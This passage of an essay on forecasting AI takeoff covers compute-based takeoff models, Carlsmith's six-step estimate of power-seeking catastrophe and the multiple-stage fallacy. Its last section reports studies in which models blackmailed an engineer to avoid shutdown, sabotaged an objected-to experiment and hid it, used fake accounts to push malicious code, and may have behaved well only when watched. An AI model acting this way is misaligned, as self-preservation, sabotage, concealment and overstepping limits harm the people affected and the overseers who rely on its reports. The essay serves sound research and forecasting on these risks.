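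Davidson estimates that if people simply kept increasing investment, effective compute would grow by about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, so takeoff would last about 8 years. Modelling investment in more detail lengthens the estimate to about 12 years, and including AI's own contribution to research and the economy shortens it to about 5. When he drew the inputs at random 10,000 times, the median takeoff lasted 2.9 years, with a 10% chance of less than 0.8 years and a 10% chance of more than 12.5. These figures assume full automation arrives before 2100.

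Davidson then moved each input from a value that makes takeoff slow to one that makes it fast, holding the others fixed. The summary published by Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called, ranks the most important inputs for takeoff speed as follows:

1. The effective compute needed to train AGI.
2. The effective FLOP gap.
3. How much faster research goes when the number of researchers doubles.
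4. The returns to software research.
5. How much easier it is to automate AI research than the rest of the economy.
6. How much the tasks that AI can't yet do hold back research.
7. How far letting AI think for longer can make up for less training.

Epoch AI, which programmed the model, calls this a "superficial sensitivity analysis" in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. One weakness is that the top two inputs are linked. The gap can't be larger than the distance from today's AI to AGI, so if AGI is easy to train, the gap must be small. Changing one input while holding the other fixed can produce combinations that make no sense.

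Davidson also ran the whole simulation with a much lower training requirement, which better shows the size of its effect. Reducing the median requirement from about 10³⁶ FLOP to about 10³¹ shortened the median takeoff from 2.9 years to 1.7 and moved the median date of full automation from 2043 to 2034. But the 80% interval for takeoff length still ran from 0.5 to 6.1 years, so even knowing the training requirement, the most important input, would leave takeoff length uncertain by a factor of 12.

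A ranking of assumptions by their effect on takeoff speed also may not hold for arrival dates. If the training requirement for AGI is fixed, a wider gap slows takeoff but brings AGI sooner, because AI that can help with research arrives earlier.

### The AI Futures Model and a simpler alternative

The AI Futures Project published a basic sensitivity analysis of its model and made the five most influential inputs the main controls on its website. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, counts 33 inputs in the model. It reports that changing one of them, how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the last, can move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

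The effect of assuming steady exponential growth depends on the other inputs. Assuming it delayed Kokotajlo's December 2025 date by five years, but by only about one year when he also used the doubling time of about four months seen in recent models. The shape of the trend therefore matters much less to someone who expects the recent pace to last.

Kwa's eight-input model doesn't use time horizon, and it excludes some of the assumptions that make takeoff fast, such as AI eventually automating every research task. Its median date for automating 99% of AI research is still 2032. The two inputs that affect that date most are how quickly software improvements become harder to find and how much more efficient software has to become for AI to automate more of the work. Kwa's range for the second implies that software has to become between 4.5 and 67 times more efficient to go from 50% to 73% automation.

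Slow automation alone would delay the median beyond 2036 only with a gain of more than 37 times. Setting the difficulty of finding improvements near the top of its range delays the median only to 2034. Kwa concludes that 99% automation would come after 2036 only if both assumptions were unfavourable, and argues that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before then unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it.

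A member of the AI Futures Project replied that the probability Kwa's model gives to 99% automation before 2040 seems implausibly high, and Kwa agreed that their own overall view was less certain than the model's forecast. Every run of the model uses an S-shaped curve to convert better software into more automation. Kwa's sensitivity analysis varies the curve's steepness, but can't show what happens if automation doesn't follow such a curve.

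### Whether the returns to software research exceed 1

Whether self-improving software progress accelerates on fixed hardware depends on whether r, the returns to software research, is above 1.

To estimate r, researchers compare how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. If both have grown steadily, r is the first growth rate divided by the second. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill did this for Epoch AI with data on OpenAI since late 2022. They estimated that its spending on computing power grew about 3.7 times a year and its staff about 2.3 times, while the training efficiency of language models improved about 3 times. The natural logarithms of those numbers are 1.3, 0.85 and 1.1. Computing power makes up about two-thirds of research spending, so they gave it a weight of 0.67:

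r = 1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

If software had improved by a factor of 3.2 a year instead of 3, r would have been just above 1. Nobody can measure software progress that precisely, so this estimate can't show whether r is above or below 1. Ho and Whitfill also measured research effort by the number of published papers, and their central estimates of r were then above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, but with very wide ranges.

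Both measures of effort leave out ideas from elsewhere. Language models use residual connections, a technique that came largely from computer vision, and OpenAI builds on academic research. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including it would lower the growth rate of effort and raise r. To measure output, Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of software progress, which could hide an acceleration after companies introduced reasoning models.

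*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* uses similar evidence but adjusts it for limited computing power and for AI becoming smarter as well as more numerous. Davidson and Houlden's median of 1.2 depends on those adjustments. The second is particularly hard to make because nobody knows whether making AI researchers twice as capable is worth more or less than having twice as many.

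Even a precise estimate of past returns might not apply to a takeoff. Economists developed the underlying formula for whole economies, where the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year. A takeoff could multiply that number by many orders of magnitude within a few years. In the formula, such a sudden increase would produce enormous progress almost at once, because there is no firm limit on how much work researchers can do in parallel. In reality, some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

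Ho and Whitfill recommend experiments as the best way to learn more. A company could test how much of past software progress came from better training data, which might not improve as easily as algorithms when AI does the research. It could also check whether ideas that work in small training runs still work in large ones. If they do, AI researchers could make a lot of progress with small experiments. But checking this at the largest scale requires a training run that only a few companies can afford.

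### Whether research runs short of computing power

The *elasticity of substitution* between labour and compute determines how much a shortage of computing power for experiments would limit automated research. It measures how easily more of one can make up for less of the other. If the elasticity is above 1, enough labour can replace compute. At exactly 1, more labour always helps, but each tenfold increase multiplies output by the same modest factor. Below 1, the supply of compute caps research output, however much labour there is.

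The table shows how many times faster research goes when labour increases and compute stays fixed. It uses the standard economic formula and gives labour an illustrative weight of one-third.

| Elasticity | 100 times the labour | 1 million times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 11 | 39,000 | no limit |
| 1 | 4.6 | 100 | no limit |
| 0.87 | 3.4 | 10 | 15 |
| 0.67 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.25 |

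The AI Futures Model's median corresponds to an elasticity of 0.87, with a range that includes 1. The team preferred a value below 1 because an elasticity of exactly 1 would mean that a fixed number of researchers could make unlimited progress with unlimited compute. Kwa doesn't find this so implausible and used 1. Kwa also argues that the choice hardly matters, because the ratio of labour to compute changes only by a factor of 10 to 100 over the period in question. The member of the AI Futures Project replied that this isn't true of their model, in which AI eventually automates all coding and labour grows much more. The table supports both points, since elasticities of 1 and 0.87 give similar results with 100 times the labour, but results that differ tenfold with a million times the labour.

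Ho and Whitfill show that limited compute could seriously weaken the feedback loop. If the elasticity is 1 and compute has a weight of two-thirds, growing AI labour without adding compute gives only a third of the returns. Their estimate of 0.96 then falls to about 0.32, and all their estimates based on papers also fall below 1. If the elasticity is below 1, the acceleration must eventually stop whatever r is, unless the company gets more compute.

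Lifland thinks that turning to research that needs fewer experiments could help companies with vast amounts of AI labour get around the compute shortage, but nobody has yet tried this at that scale. Past data can't settle the matter either, because labour and compute have both been growing quickly. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they achieve. That would be good evidence about moderate shortages, but a takeoff could create a far more extreme one.

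A similar limit applies when AI can do only some research tasks. If AI automates half the tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, which doubles output. Output might rise further if abundant AI labour on the automated half partly makes up for slow human work on the rest. Davidson's best guess allows a total gain of up to 8 times, while the AI Futures Model's setting for coding allows about 2.8 times. Kwa assumes that no such substitution is possible, so output only doubles. When AI has automated three-quarters of the tasks, these limits rise to 64, 8 and 4 times. The assumed degree of substitution therefore has a large effect on how much AI speeds up research before it can do every task.

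### How far away the software ceiling is

In Davidson and Houlden's model, r falls steadily to zero as software approaches its ceiling, so the effect of the starting value of r depends strongly on the distance to the ceiling. The table shows how many orders of magnitude progress accelerates over before r falls below 1, for the nearest and farthest ceilings they consider.

| | Ceiling 6 away | Ceiling 16 away |
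|---|---|---|
| r starts at 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| r starts at 1.2 | 1 | 2.7 |
| r starts at 3 | 4 | 10.7 |

Moving the ceiling can't cause an acceleration if r starts below 1, but if r starts at 3, the ceiling largely determines how much progress an acceleration could produce. A sensitivity analysis that held r at 1.2 would miss most of this effect.

The ceiling on intelligence probably has less effect on when superintelligence arrives than on how far AI goes beyond that point. The AI Futures Project found that, in its model, it usually slows the path to superintelligence only somewhat. Nobody has a good way to measure the ceiling in advance.

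### Whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially

The AI Futures Project expects the time-horizon trend to steepen, partly because AI should eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, an ability that no finite horizon can describe. It has also argued that extending the horizon from one month to two months requires fewer new skills than extending it from one day to two days. The horizon has also grown faster since 2024 than it did before.

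This last point is weak evidence for a steepening trend. Kokotajlo noted that progress on other benchmarks sped up at the same time, and that companies had just begun to greatly increase reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its successes and failures. They can't keep increasing it at that rate once it takes up most of their training compute. Growth in the time horizon could even slow if it depends on total compute. In one projection based on OpenAI's expected compute growth, models reach a one-month horizon at 80% reliability seven years later than they would if the trend simply continued.

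In 2025 a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of the timelines model behind *AI 2027*. The modelers had given roughly 40% probability to a version in which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the time needed for n doublings is

4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1 months

This total cannot exceed 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite by then, whatever its starting length. The table shows how long it takes to reach a ten-year horizon, which was Lifland's threshold for a superhuman coder (a slightly more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder). The calculations use 2,000 working hours a year and leave out any speedup in research from AI.

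| Starting horizon | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes (the actual value used) | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 234 months | 45 months |

Starting from a horizon of 15 nanoseconds, too short for an AI to do anything useful, delays the forecast arrival date by more than 13 years under steady growth, but by only eight months if each doubling takes less time than the last. When a Reddit user tried this change in the full simulation, the median arrival date moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still in mid-2026. In this part of the model, the forecast depended mostly on the choice of growth curve and little on how capable AI was at the time.

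Titotal also objected that the modelers had treated the 10% as certain, although it was one of the most influential numbers in the model. Titotal's other complaints were that the modelers had done very little to check the model against data and that their written description didn't always match the code.

Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before publication and accepted some of its points. He agreed to drop one argument for faster-than-exponential growth and, in an updated version, gave the 10% a range of values. The team said it would welcome more validation but couldn't provide it for now without leaving out highly relevant factors. It defended adjusting estimates by judgment and thought even an imperfect model was worth having.

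That is a fair defence of building the model, since someone who refuses to model takeoff still has to guess. But it doesn't justify leaving out uncertainty about the curve. A simple sensitivity analysis would have shown how much the results depended on the curve, and the original forecast should have included this prominently.

### When rebuilding the model matters more than new data

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced that model with the AI Futures Model, which, with median inputs, forecast a superhuman coder in December 2031. The old model had given January 2027 if doubling times shrank and September 2028 if they stayed constant, so the new date was about three to five years later. The team attributed the five-year difference to the following causes.

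| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Less benefit from AI's help with research before the milestone | 2 years |
| New estimates of the inputs, mainly for time horizon | 1 year |
| Slower expected growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Counting the computing power needed for experiments | 1 year |

Only about 0.6 years of the total came from slower-than-expected growth in the 80% time horizon. Much of the rest came from correcting mistakes. The old model did not account for software improvements becoming harder to find, and a bug exaggerated how much AI would speed up research along the way. The team said these modelling improvements changed its views more than new evidence did.

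The new model also made a very fast takeoff less likely, mainly because it used a new way of estimating how quickly AI's research taste improves. In the old model, each doubling of AI's speed-up of research took about 0.7 times as long as the last. Doubling times shrank at least that fast in only 17% of the new model's runs.

These corrections support titotal's view that the old model's structure was unreliable, but they don't show that later dates are right. By April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues had moved his median date for the Automated Coder earlier by about a year and a half, and METR's assessment of Anthropic in the autumn prompted another large move in the same direction. Within a year, much of the delay that rebuilding the model had added to the forecast was gone. New evidence can therefore move a forecast as much as the model's structure can, especially when it directly measures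 an influential input, such as how much AI is already speeding up research.

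## Breaking the path to human outcomes into conditional steps

Takeoff models estimate when AI might surpass people and how quickly, but not what then happens to people, and there is no trend to extend for that question. Forecasters usually list the steps that would lead to an outcome, give each a probability, and multiply. For three steps, the rule is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

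where the vertical bar means "given". The rule is exact, but each probability has to be conditional on all the earlier steps. To estimate the chance of C, a forecaster has to imagine a world in which A and B have already happened, and ask what else would probably be true there.

### Carlsmith's six steps

Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, made the best-known estimate of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He estimated the probability that by 2070 humanity permanently loses power to AI systems it can't control. His argument concerns what he calls APS ("advanced, planning, strategically aware") systems. These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining or losing power over people would affect those plans.

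| Step, given all the earlier ones | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines: it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives: there are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty: it is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
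| High-impact failures: some deployed systems seek power in ways that together do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe: the loss destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith put the probability that alignment would be difficult at only 40%, because training against visible power-seeking might work well and ordinary testing should catch many problems before deployment. He was more pessimistic about high-impact failures. He expected early warnings, but thought less cautious companies would deploy risky systems anyway and pressure others to follow. On disempowerment, he noted that $1 trillion in damage, about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, is very far from a total loss of control. Failures on that scale could also lead to recalls, new laws and international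 agreements.

He would have added a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't fit all six steps. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to over 10%. He described the numbers as unstable. Low and high values for the steps gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. The total doesn't cover people misusing AI that works as intended, and it isn't a probability of extinction.

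Events since 2021 have largely settled the steps on timelines and incentives. In September 2026 OpenAI published its AI's solution to a Millennium Prize problem, and companies compete to sell systems that plan and carry out hours of programming work. It is harder to judge how well these systems understand power, so a strict reader might put timelines a little below 100%. If both steps are set to 100% and the others stay the same, the total is

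0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 9.9%

Carlsmith's estimate therefore nearly doubles without any new evidence that AI is dangerous. But this shortcut assumes that the later steps don't depend on when AI arrives. Carlsmith was hopeful about alignment partly because 50 years is a long time to make progress on it. Early arrival removes much of that time and leaves more years before 2070 in which something can go wrong, though it also lets researchers study real systems instead of imagined ones.

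The other four steps are still in dispute, including the assumption that many different goals would tend to lead AI to seek power. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad raises five challenges to the mathematical results people often cite to support this assumption.

### Where forecasters disagree

Splitting a forecast into steps shows where people disagree. Open Philanthropy asked a dozen people to review Carlsmith's report, and their overall estimates, collected in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), ranged from 0.00002% to over 77%. The forecasting firm Good Judgment later put the same steps to a group of superforecasters. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2023) reports their median answers. The table compares these medians with Carlsmith's own answers and those of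 two reviewers who now work on the AI Futures Model.

| | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Eli Lifland | Daniel Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 80% | 65% | 77% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% | 75% | 75% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 25% | 90% | 90% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 80% | 95% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 95% | 98% |
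| Product of the steps | 5% | 0.2% | 30% | 44% |
| Overall probability stated | 5% | 1% | 30% | 65% |

The superforecasters' probabilities for the first three steps, which end with alignment proving difficult, multiply to 42%, compared with 21% for Carlsmith's. Their probabilities for the last three multiply to 0.5%, compared with 25% for his. The disagreement is therefore almost entirely about whether failures would escalate and how bad the result would be, so evidence that AI is arriving sooner would do little to resolve it. Carlsmith adds that the last step is largely an ethical question, on which he sees less reason to defer to skilled forecasters.

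### The multiple-stage fallacy

Where the last two columns differ, the overall probability people stated is higher than the product of their steps, as critics of long chains would expect. In *The multiple stage fallacy*, Yudkowsky (2016) argues that almost any event can be made to look unlikely by listing enough stages and multiplying. His example is an August 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave each one 50%, for a total of about 2%. Once Trump had passed four of them, his chance by the same reasoning was 25%, while prediction markets put it at 74%.

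Yudkowsky blames three habits. People forget to condition on the earlier stages, or don't adjust enough when they try, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than seeing one. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. They also avoid extreme probabilities, which matters more as the number of steps grows. Someone who never goes above 80% for any step can't give a six-step outcome more than about 26%, however strong the evidence. If they gave each step 95%, the outcome would get about 74%.

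One famous upset is weak evidence of a general bias, because events with a 2% chance sometimes happen, and Yudkowsky concedes that a low starting probability might not have been crazy. Yudkowsky had also criticised Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that frozen bodies could be revived. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were all conditional, and that he wanted to see more examples of people using the method before anyone called it a fallacy.

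Carlsmith had anticipated the objection, and answered that some outcomes do require many things to happen, which a shorter argument can hide. He also rewrote his argument in three steps, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admitted that this was a limited test, since he was already used to thinking in six steps. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about AI, gave the same three steps 85%, 95% and 95%, or 77% in total, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021). Since both men used the same steps, the number of steps can't explain the gap between 5% and 77%.

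The superforecasters' results don't settle the matter either, because the medians for separate steps needn't multiply to the median of the totals. Suppose three people give a pair of steps 80% and 10%, 10% and 80%, and 10% and 10%. The median for each step is 10%, so the medians multiply to 1%. But the three people's totals are 8%, 8% and 1%, with a median of 8%. The two figures differ even though nobody made a mistake. Kokotajlo's 44% and 65% are better evidence of a real gap, since they come from one person, but he had the fallacy in mind when he reviewed the report.

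*Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* (2024) describes an experiment in which participants estimated how likely a decision-maker was to act, then the lowest chance of success at which the decision-maker would act and the chance of success the decision-maker expected. Participants who put the expected chance above the minimum should have given the action more than 50%. After working through the parts, 30% of participants changed their answers, but this made only 12.8% of the inconsistent answers in that group consistent. Splitting a question can therefore change people's answers, but the experiment measured consistency rather than accuracy and didn't use a long chain of events, so we can't use it to determine whether chains like Carlsmith's produce estimates that are too low.

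### When the steps share a cause

The failure to condition is easiest to see with numbers. Take three steps that each have a 50% chance. If they are independent, the chance of all three is 0.5³, or 12.5%. Now suppose that a hidden factor is present in half of possible worlds. Where it is present, each step has a 90% chance, and where it is absent, each has a 10% chance. Every step still has a 50% chance on average, but the chance of all three is

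0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 0.3645 + 0.0005 = 36.5%

The chain rule gives the same answer if the forecaster applies it correctly. Once the first step has happened, there is a 90% chance that the hidden factor is present, so the next step has a chance of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. After two steps the factor is almost certainly present, so the last step has a chance of 89%. The product of 50%, 82% and 89% is 36.5%. A forecaster who writes down 50% three times has used the average chance of each step instead of its chance given that the earlier steps happened.

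In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith recommends making a cause shared by several steps into a separate step. For example, if Trump's skill as a campaigner would decide every stage of the nomination, a forecaster should first estimate the probability that he has that skill. For AI, Carlsmith suggests fast takeoff and the general incompetence of institutions as possible shared causes. Another possible shared cause is that the pessimists understand the subject better. If they turn out to be right about either when AI arrives or how hard alignment is, that is a reason to trust them more on the other, even though the two may be otherwise unrelated.

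Dependence between steps can also lower the overall probability. A failure that does $1 trillion of damage might frighten governments into strict controls, which would make disempowerment less likely than if early failures had done less damage. A forecaster therefore can't correct for dependence by raising every estimate.

### Listing what safety requires

Soares's main complaint was that Carlsmith had listed only what catastrophe requires. *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (Soares, 2022) lists what survival requires. A leading organisation needs a workable plan for using AGI safely and enough time to carry it out. Researchers need to notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it. The organisation must also tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure and avoid leaking its technology to less careful rivals. Soares put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes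 above 90%.

A forecast can reverse depending on whether the forecaster lists the steps required for catastrophe or those required for safety. Suppose a forecaster lists three independent steps required for catastrophe and gives each a 50% chance. The chance of catastrophe is then 12.5%. If the three steps are instead required for safety, the chance of safety is 12.5%, which makes the chance of catastrophe 87.5%.

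Lifland (2022), in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, gives a reason to take the second list seriously. Safety requires that nobody deploys a system that would take over, but people thinking about catastrophe tend to picture one AI system and ask whether it would. For example, if 20 developers each have an independent 95% chance of never deploying such a system, the chance that all 20 avoid it is only 36%. Carlsmith agreed that this kind of stability matters but thought forecasting a good future in general was too broad, because it would include misuse of AI and every other threat to humanity.

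Soares's list has the same weakness as a long chain of steps towards catastrophe. He accepts that its items are correlated, mainly through how competently humanity acts, so the chance of survival is higher than the product of their individual probabilities. That chance also can't fall below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence, however many problems he lists. Carlsmith objects that people might not need everything on such a list to survive. For instance, a mediocre research field could be enough if alignment turns out to be easy. In a comment on the 2022 essay, titotal, the critic of the *AI 2027* timelines model, pointed out that Soares assumes, without stating it as a premise, that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity.

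A similar problem arises when any one of several routes is enough to produce an outcome. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) argues that AI could quickly outperform people through any of several advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability. The formula that turns a yearly risk into a cumulative one also applies to independent routes, so four routes at 30% each give a 76% chance that at least one works, and a fifth raises this to 83%. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns that listing extra routes can make almost anything look likely, which is Yudkowsky's fallacy in reverse. If one obstacle would block either all the routes or none of them, the chance that at least one works stays at 30% however many there are.

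### A survey of one link

In August 2025 METR published a pilot survey, run with the Forecasting Research Institute, on what would happen if AI began to automate AI research. Eight experts and ten superforecasters estimated how likely AI progress was to triple in speed, meaning that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did from 2018 through 2023. The survey also covered four extreme events, including world energy consumption doubling or halving within a year and disasters on the scale of COVID-19.

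| Median probability | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold acceleration | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI outperforms human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| Each of the four extreme events | over 18% | under 0.5% |

The two groups nearly agreed about acceleration once they assumed that AI could do month-long research projects. They still disagreed widely about the effects on society, even when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. Both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions, but the estimates remained far apart because the starting points were so different. For example, doubling estimates of 0.4% and 18% gives 0.8% and 36%.

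The written explanations show that people understood the condition differently, which makes their conditional forecasts hard to compare. Experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived. Superforecasters were divided on this, and they expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the extreme events. More precise wording might have removed some of the disagreement, but it probably wouldn't have closed a gap of more than thirtyfold.

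The pattern matches the answers to Carlsmith's steps, where superforecasters also disagreed with more worried people about the consequences of advanced AI. But the evidence is thin, because the sample was tiny and unrepresentative. Participants' answers to several questions differed by several orders of magnitude, so one or two different people could have changed a median considerably. The experts' median barely changed when they assumed much more capable AI, which is odd and may be due to chance, since there were only eight of them. The extreme events are also imperfect measures of harm, because energy consumption could double during a boom that leaves most people better off.

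### Checking a chain

A forecaster can catch many of these errors by writing down a direct estimate of catastrophe before splitting the question into steps, then building one chain of steps to catastrophe and another to lasting safety. Suppose the direct estimate is 20%, the first chain gives a 5% chance of catastrophe, and the second gives a 30% chance of safety. That leaves 65% for outcomes that neither chain covers, such as lasting rule by a small group. If the forecaster thinks those outcomes deserve only 25%, the two chains' estimates are 40 percentage points too low in total.

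Looking for steps that conflict is better than averaging the totals, which would hide the mistake. For example, Carlsmith's 40% for disempowerment implies a 60% chance that people stop a trillion-dollar failure from becoming a permanent loss of power. Someone who accepts that figure but gives governments only a 20% chance of responding competently in the safety chain has to explain what else would prevent that loss.

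The next check is for a cause that several steps share. In this illustration, the forecaster puts a 40% chance on institutions handling AI badly and 60% on their handling it well, and estimates three of Carlsmith's steps separately for each case.

| | Handled badly (40%) | Handled well (60%) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment difficulty | 60% | 30% | 42% |
| High-impact failures | 80% | 50% | 62% |
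| Disempowerment | 70% | 20% | 40% |
| All three | 34% | 3% | 15% |

Multiplying the three averages gives only 10%, so ignoring the shared cause would lower the estimate by a third. The averages are close to Carlsmith's figures for these steps. He meant his figures as conditional probabilities, so they may already account for a shared cause, but anyone who uses them should check.

A shared cause can also make one bad outcome less likely and another more likely. Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) gives the example of restricting the most advanced AI to governments and trusted companies. This might reduce the risk from dangerous uses but could help a small group take power. A forecaster who comes to expect such restrictions should recalculate both probabilities.

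## Uncertainty about alignment and politics, and how it combines with takeoff speed

The chance that a takeoff ends badly depends heavily on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and on politics, particularly whether companies and governments deliberately hold AI back. Takeoff models leave out both factors. A good deal of evidence about both appeared in 2026, but almost none of it concerns systems as capable as those in the forecasts.

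### How hard alignment is, and whether today's results carry over

A forecaster needs to estimate how hard it is to align very capable systems and, separately, how well results on present models predict results on later ones. Optimism about today's models doesn't settle either question. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (evhub, 2025) calls most current language models "pretty well aligned" and would probably choose the considered values of Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model, over those of a typical person. He is still very worried about later systems, and uses a graph by his colleague Chris Olah that spreads probability over many levels of difficulty. MIRI's researchers are near the pessimistic end of that range. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with roughly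 today's understanding.

Tests on present models can't easily show how later models will behave. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) calls situations in which an AI could successfully go rogue "dangerous inputs". Developers can train and test a model in situations where going rogue would fail, but they need it to behave well on dangerous inputs too. A weak model rarely meets a dangerous input, because any attempt it made to go rogue would fail. With a strong model, the most informative test is too dangerous to run, because failing it could itself cause a catastrophe.

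*Training for Alignment* (Gao and Wolitzky, 2026) models mathematically when good behaviour in training carries over to other situations. A trainer picks some situations and prescribes what a biased agent should do in them. The agent complies in those situations, and its bias shifts partway towards fitting the training. This shift changes what it does in all the other situations. Training can be very useful if the trainer knows which biases are possible and having no bias is one of them. But it has no benefit if any pattern of bias is possible, because the agent can then fit its training without changing its behaviour elsewhere. The model contains no data about AI, but it implies that good behaviour in training is evidence about other situations only if something limits the kinds of bias a system can have. Nobody yet knows what those limits are for very capable AI.

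### What researchers found in 2026

The most encouraging experiments concern a known fault. In 2025 researchers found that models from several companies would sometimes misbehave badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, gave Claude Sonnet 4 several kinds of extra training and measured how often it misbehaved, averaged over three such dilemmas. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

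| Extra training | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| 30 million tokens of very similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
| About the same amount, with the AI also explaining its ethical reasons | 3% |
| 85 million tokens of the same | 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to people who face dilemmas of their own | about 1% |

The last row matters most for forecasting. In that training, a person faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice, yet the improvement carried over to cases where the AI itself had to act. The model also did better in a broader automated audit. Training on near-copies of the test was less reliable. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained that way, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than later models in situations unlike its training. Two models with the same test score can therefore differ greatly in how well that result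 carries over to other situations.

Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with small and medium-sized models and say they have no systematic evidence about how their methods scale. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, tested scaling over a small range of model sizes. They had AI agents look for fixes for ten known failures, such as deception and flattery. The best fixes also worked on tests the agents hadn't used and on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they outperformed the methods that 28 experienced researchers devised in up to eight hours each. If AI can do alignment research this well, a fast takeoff could speed up safety work too.

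But takeoff covers a much larger increase in effective compute, four orders of magnitude in Davidson's best guess in the Full Takeoff Model. A model 4.7 times larger represents perhaps 1.3 orders of magnitude, even if training compute grows with the square of model size. Each of the ten failures also already had a public benchmark, which an unnoticed failure would lack.

Researchers keep finding new failures after fixing old ones. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for failures in 14 recent models. In one simulation, which covered 12 of them, an AI company's research agent had to run an experiment it had already objected to. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Only one of the other 11 models hid its interference, in one of its 20 runs. Lynch and colleagues searched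 for scenarios that produce failures, partly by trying them on Gemini, so these rates don't show how often models do this in ordinary use. Gemini also remarked in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test, which makes it harder to know what it would do in a real job.

The UK AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and without the usual safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs in ways that affected outside people and organisations. It used fake accounts to press a real developer into approving malicious code (XenoSpectrum, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*, 2026). Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was because of better training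 or because the models detected that they were being watched. This disagreement matters more to a forecaster than the improvement does, because better training might carry over to real use, while good behaviour that depends on being watched would not.

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published in December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, is less hopeful about training. Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the experiments with ethical advice, which showed that some training carries over and some doesn't, but it suggests that the successes are not yet typical. Lindsey adds that newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so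 developers may find it harder to catch misbehaviour by reading what a model writes. If this continues, evidence about alignment could become less reliable as it becomes more important.

### Why such evidence moves a credence only modestly

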